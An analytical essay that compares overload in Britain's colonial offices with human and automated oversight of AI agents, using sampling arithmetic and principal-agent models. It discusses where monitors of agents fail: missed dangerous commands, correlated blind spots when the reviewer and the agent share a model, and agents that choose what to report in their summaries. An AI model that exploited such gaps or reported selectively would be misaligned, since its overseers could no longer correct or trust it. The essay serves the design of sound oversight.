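A supervisor with far too much to read has to choose what to look at. Suppose an agent takes *N* actions a day and a reviewer reads *R* of them, picked at random. Each bad action has a chance *R*/*N* of being read, and the reviewer has a chance *s* of noticing that an action he reads is bad. On average, he catches a share *sR*/*N* of the bad actions.

Suppose AI agents take 10,000 actions a day and one reviewer reads for six hours, like a senior Colonial Office clerk. At a minute each, he reads 360 actions, or 3.6%. If he notices 80% of the bad actions he reads, he catches 2.9% of all bad actions. With ten bad actions a day, he would catch one roughly every three and a half days.

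Reading faster, at ten seconds each, he would get through 2,160 actions. But if his chance of noticing a bad one fell to 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's paid testers, he would catch only 2.9% of the bad ones. He could even glance at all 10,000 for about two seconds each. If he noticed 5%, as the testers did late in their sessions, he would do slightly better than the careful reader, though probably nobody could keep up even that rate for 10,000 actions.

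Choosing the right actions to read helps the supervisor much more than reading faster. Suppose an automated filter performs as Anthropic's automated reviewer did in its March tests, catching 83% of harmful actions and wrongly flagging 0.4% of harmless ones. It would flag about 48 actions a day, eight of them harmful, and he could read them all in under an hour.

| How he spends the six hours | Actions read | Chance of noticing a bad one | Share of bad actions caught |
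|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, one minute each | 360 | 80% | 2.9% |
| Random choice, ten seconds each | 2,160 | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| Everything, about two seconds each | 10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| Flagged actions first, then a random choice | 48 + 312 | 80% | 67% |

The last row is optimistic. The 83% comes from only 52 real cases, and the 80% is an assumption. Anthropic's testers refused only 15% of the dangerous commands that its automated reviewer had blocked, though nobody had told them these commands were suspect. A human who reviews the log after the agent has acted may also find a deletion that he cannot undo.

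Nearly all the gain comes from the first 48 minutes. In the remaining five hours of random reading, he would find one more bad action about every 23 working days. Those hours are still worthwhile because they are his only check on what the filter misses. But the check is slow. If he read 312 unflagged actions a day for 20 days and found nothing wrong, the filter could still be missing about six bad actions a day.

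The clerks in London were a filter of this kind. In the more pessimistic estimate for 1886, a permanent under-secretary who spent half his day reading could get through 1,950 papers, or 8% of the total. Chosen at random, those papers would have contained 8% of the serious problems, but he saw a much larger share if his clerks knew which papers to put on top.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

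Queueing and sampling models describe the supervisor's time but leave out the interests of the person being supervised. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models both. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. The principal in the model could be a board of directors and the agent a manager.

The agent looks for a project to propose. He finds out which projects are good with probability *e*, and the principal finds out for herself with probability *E*. Both can improve their chances by working harder, at a cost. If she is informed, she chooses the project she likes best. If only he is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. She does so because some projects are bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse, while his favourite will on average do her some good. Their expected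 payoffs are:

*u*P = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*P(*E*)

*u*A = *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*A(*e*)

*B* is her profit from her favourite project, and *b* is his private benefit from his own favourite. *α* is the fraction of *B* that she expects when his favourite goes ahead, and *β* is the fraction of *b* that he expects when hers does. The *g* terms are the costs of their efforts.

Each of them increases effort until its marginal benefit equals its marginal cost. For her, the marginal benefit is (1 − *αe*)*B*, so the better his proposals are, the less she gains by checking them. If he always has a proposal and it gives her 97% of *B*, full information is worth only the remaining 3% to her. For him, the marginal benefit is (1 − *E*)*b*, so he puts in less effort when he expects her to overrule him.

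Overload makes it harder for her to give attention. In this numerical example, *B* and *b* are both 1, *α* is 0.6, and the costs are *kE*²/2 for her and *e*²/2 for him. The columns show what happens when *k*, which scales the cost of her attention, rises from 2 to 8. The fourth row assumes that *α* is the chance that they both want the same project.

| | *k* = 2 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| She is informed (*E*) | 29% | 5% |
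| He has a proposal (*e*) | 71% | 95% |
| She approves his proposal without being informed | 51% | 89% |
| She approves one that she would not have chosen | 20% | 36% |
| Her payoff after the cost of her effort | 0.51 | 0.58 |

In the second column she still has the right to decide everything, but she decides almost nothing. With these numbers she is better off, because he works harder when he expects to get his way and she saves the effort of checking, though other numbers could leave her worse off. Aghion and Tirole argue that the best organisations are always somewhat overloaded, because a principal with time to spare cannot credibly promise not to interfere.

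The benefit of overload depends on the agent trying harder. If the agent has a proposal 71% of the time however closely the supervisor watches, her payoff falls from 0.51 to 0.45 when attention takes her more effort. A governor may well have shown more initiative when he expected London to support him. There is little reason to think that a coding agent tries harder when its user approves without reading, so overload is mostly a loss for that user.

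The model also assumes that the agent's favourite project always does the principal some good. This is roughly true of a competent governor on an ordinary day, but not of an AI agent whose command would wipe a live database. Aghion and Tirole suggest in a footnote that if one project would harm the principal, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that he is not proposing that one. This only works if she can verify the proof.

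Several of their extensions fit the London offices closely:

- **Reversal after the fact.** A principal may let the agent start without permission and keep the right to stop him. If stopping him costs £5,000, she will overrule a mistake that costs her £8,000 and accept one that costs £3,000, even when she knows about both. Mill described London's position in similar terms in 1852.
- **Urgency.** If delay is expensive, she approves after a shorter investigation. An official who had to send news from India on to Britain, quoted in *Informational regimes, power/knowledge and the imperial state* (2016), complained that he once had to write the official bulletin from a single borrowed Calcutta newspaper because the mail was about to close.
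- **Several principals.** When two supervisors with different aims can each veto a decision, the agent may gain or lose. In the 1836 education case the agent gained, because he had already acted and what Hobhouse vetoed was the criticism.
- **Deliberate restraint.** A principal may want a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, since she knows what she is letting pass. Sir George Murray's praise of inactivity may have been restraint of this sort, but on the file the two look alike.

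A principal can also make approval safer by raising *α* through recruitment, career rewards and rules about what the agent may do. London chose its governors and could promote or dismiss them. Hill, in *The Agency Problem of Empire*, treats the Colonial Office's control of governors as an agency problem and studies their salaries from 1864 to 1911, using the spread of the telegraph as a test. A company that builds AI agents uses training and restricted access instead. In either case, a supervisor who has chosen the agent well can safely read less.

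### Inspection and complaints

A supervisor can also wait for somebody to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. With a "fire alarm", it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups report what the agency has done wrong. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that alarms are more efficient for Congress, since other people do most of the work of finding problems. A Congress that rarely inspects anything may therefore still be doing its job.

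An alarm works only if somebody notices the harm, gets word to the supervisor and is believed. To take some invented fractions, if half the people a governor harmed understood what he had done, a third of those got a letter to London, and officials there believed half the letters, they would learn of about 8% of the harms. That is nearly three times the share caught by a supervisor who carefully reads a random sample of actions, and it takes very little reading.

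*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) reviews later work on the weaknesses of the idea. The economist Canice Prendergast pointed out that clients complain when an official wrongly refuses them something, but not when he wrongly grants it. Deborah Beim and colleagues found that a higher court can come to ignore a judge who raises the alarm too often. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) add that congressional committees spend considerable resources on monitoring, so alarms have not replaced inspection.

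The offices relied heavily on alarms, which could fail because nobody raised them or because London didn't believe them. Planters had no reason to report a governor who favoured them. London believed Philip's account of the Cape but discounted Underhill's account of Jamaica. The rule that colonists had to write through the governor made things worse, because complaints about a governor had to pass through him. The Indian governments had a better arrangement, in which members of council recorded their opinions and a dissent went to London with the papers. Cameron and Gordon describe a similar idea in American courts, where a dissenting judge can alert the Supreme Court to a decision it would want to reverse.

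Alarms are less useful for much of what AI agents do. A colleague will complain if an agent deletes his work, but nobody will complain about an unnoticed weakness in the code. The person best placed to complain is often the user who approved the action. Outsiders affected by an agent, such as customers or the owners of another website, may not know that an agent was involved or whom to tell.

### The offices and the agents compared

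No published work seems to compare the load on the London offices with human review of AI agents, so critics have probably not tested the comparison made here. Several works come close. Hill applies agency theory to colonial governors but does not discuss AI. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the same theory, together with the law of agency, to AI agents. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* argues more cautiously that the value of such models depends on whether they capture the relevant features of AI risk.

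Snow, in *What LLMs mean for "Agency"*, compares AI agents to the enslaved craftsmen who repaired ships in eighteenth-century Antigua. The slaveholders needed these men to use their judgment, and the men used it to help runaways escape into the Royal Navy. Snow writes about control, not the volume of decisions to review. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses the colonisation of Australia as an analogy for AI, but the AI systems correspond to the colonisers. People arguing informally online about AI takeover have also used the governor of India as an example of a subordinate whose ruler learns months later what he has done. One objection to this example is that the conquered peoples had lost either way.

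How well the comparison fits depends on the kind of AI review. A permission prompt differs from a log of finished actions at least as much as either differs from a dispatch.

| | Dispatch to London | Permission prompt | Log of an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items judged | Probably high for clerks, lower for ministers | Unknown | Tiny for people |
| If the supervisor does nothing | The act usually stands | The agent waits | The action stands |
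| Who reads for the supervisor | Clerks | An automated reviewer, if the user turns it on | Automated systems |
| What one item contains | Weeks or months of business, in the governor's words | One command | Every step, without a summary |

The queue model fits the Colonial Office well if it is applied to the slowest official. Papers passed through several officials in turn, so the office could deal with them no faster than that official did. In 1886 the clerks had time to spare but the permanent under-secretary did not, so more clerks would have helped only if he had let them settle more business themselves.

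Agents usually make changes far too quickly for the queue model to be useful. Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, notes that delegating to an AI agent resembles delegating to a person in many ways, but that an agent can make thousands of changes before a person completes one. No realistic number of human reviewers could judge all of them, so the result depends on how somebody selects the few that people see. Some companies have stopped trying to review their agents' code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* quotes StrongDM's instruction to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the company has given its agents formal as well as real authority.

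A governor normally acted first and reported afterwards, so his act stood if London was too overloaded to respond. A permission prompt instead works like a reserved bill, which had no effect until London approved it. An agent's action is therefore approved by default only when the reviewer clicks by reflex or has granted standing permission.

Aghion and Tirole's treatment of urgency suggests why users resort to these. The user loses the agent's work while it waits for approval, and this happens at every prompt, including the great majority that are harmless. If his attention is valuable enough, it is rational for him to give up prior approval and correct mistakes afterwards. The British government made a similar choice when it stopped reserving Canadian bills. But it had two years to annul an act, whereas a user may have no chance to reverse a deletion. He would do better to keep prompts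 for actions he cannot undo, and Claude Code partly follows this principle when it allows edits inside a project without asking.

Logs, and finished code that a team's rules let through unreviewed, are closer to the dispatch.

**Who reads for the supervisor.** In the sampling model, the outcome depends mostly on which papers are selected, so the person or system that sorts them has a great deal of power. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's theory to AI systems that advise managers. A system that chooses which options to present and how to describe the trade-offs can gain real authority while the managers keep the formal right to sign. Stephen had this kind of influence through his minutes, and an automated monitor has it when it picks which transcripts reach a person.

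The two cases differ in how quickly the supervisor can add readers. The Colonial Office needed years to train a good clerk and had to ask the Treasury for the money. A company can start another thousand copies of an automated reviewer the same afternoon, so it can check every action, whereas no London office could have checked every line of every enclosure.

The extra copies may not add much, though. Suppose an automated reviewer misses 11% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's did. Two reviewers that made independent mistakes would together miss about 1.2%. If half of the misses are commands that every copy would miss, two copies would miss 5.8%, and no number of copies would get below 5.5%. When the reviewer and the agent come from the same company or are the same model, the commands the reviewer misses may well be those the agent tends to attempt. Stephen's clerks shared some of his assumptions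 and might keep quiet about mistakes they noticed, but they had not all learned from the same source.

Naito objects to automated review more generally. An AI system that checks another can make mistakes, so somebody must check the checker, and a person who signs off because an unchecked AI approved the work is certifying something nobody has reviewed. This is a good argument against trusting automated review blindly, but checking the checker takes much less work than checking everything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slipping known errors into the items sent to human reviewers for approval and measuring how many they catch. A company can test an automated reviewer the same way. The test covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, so the company's staff still need to read some items at random.

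A reliable reader can also lead its supervisor to make less effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models a principal who can give a decision to a person or to an AI system whose choices are closer to what she wants. If she wants the person to keep investigating, she is more likely to let him decide, and she invests less in making the AI reliable. A company that wants its programmers to keep reading code faces the same problem, because every improvement in the automated reviewer gives them less reason to read it.

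A dispatch could cover several months of a colony's business, along with the governor's reasons and his selection of the papers, while an AI agent's approval prompt shows one command. This difference affects both how long an item takes to review and how it can mislead. An official could judge from a dispatch whether a policy made sense, provided the governor had told him what mattered. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate volunteers information that makes his superior's investigation easier only if he expects to do better when she decides than when she leaves the choice to him (*β* > *e*). A governor whose aims differed from London's therefore had good reason to report little, and reporting too little was the main official complaint against Eardley Wilmot.

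Claude Code shows the user the command it is about to run, so an agent can't leave the command out. But the user doesn't see the command's purpose, much like an official who receives every voucher from the colonial treasury, one at a time, without a letter explaining what the money is for.

Some researchers want AI review to work more like reading dispatches. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that one person can't review every decision of a fleet of agents that never stops. The reviewer would instead decide which agents deserve attention, with rules for when an agent must stop and ask, and with summaries of what the agents have done over time in place of an explanation of each decision. The summaries would save a great deal of reading and make patterns easier to see. But if the agents wrote them, they would gain the advantage colonial governors had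 of choosing what to report. A company could reduce that advantage by having a different model write the summaries from the full log, and by checking a random few against the log by hand.
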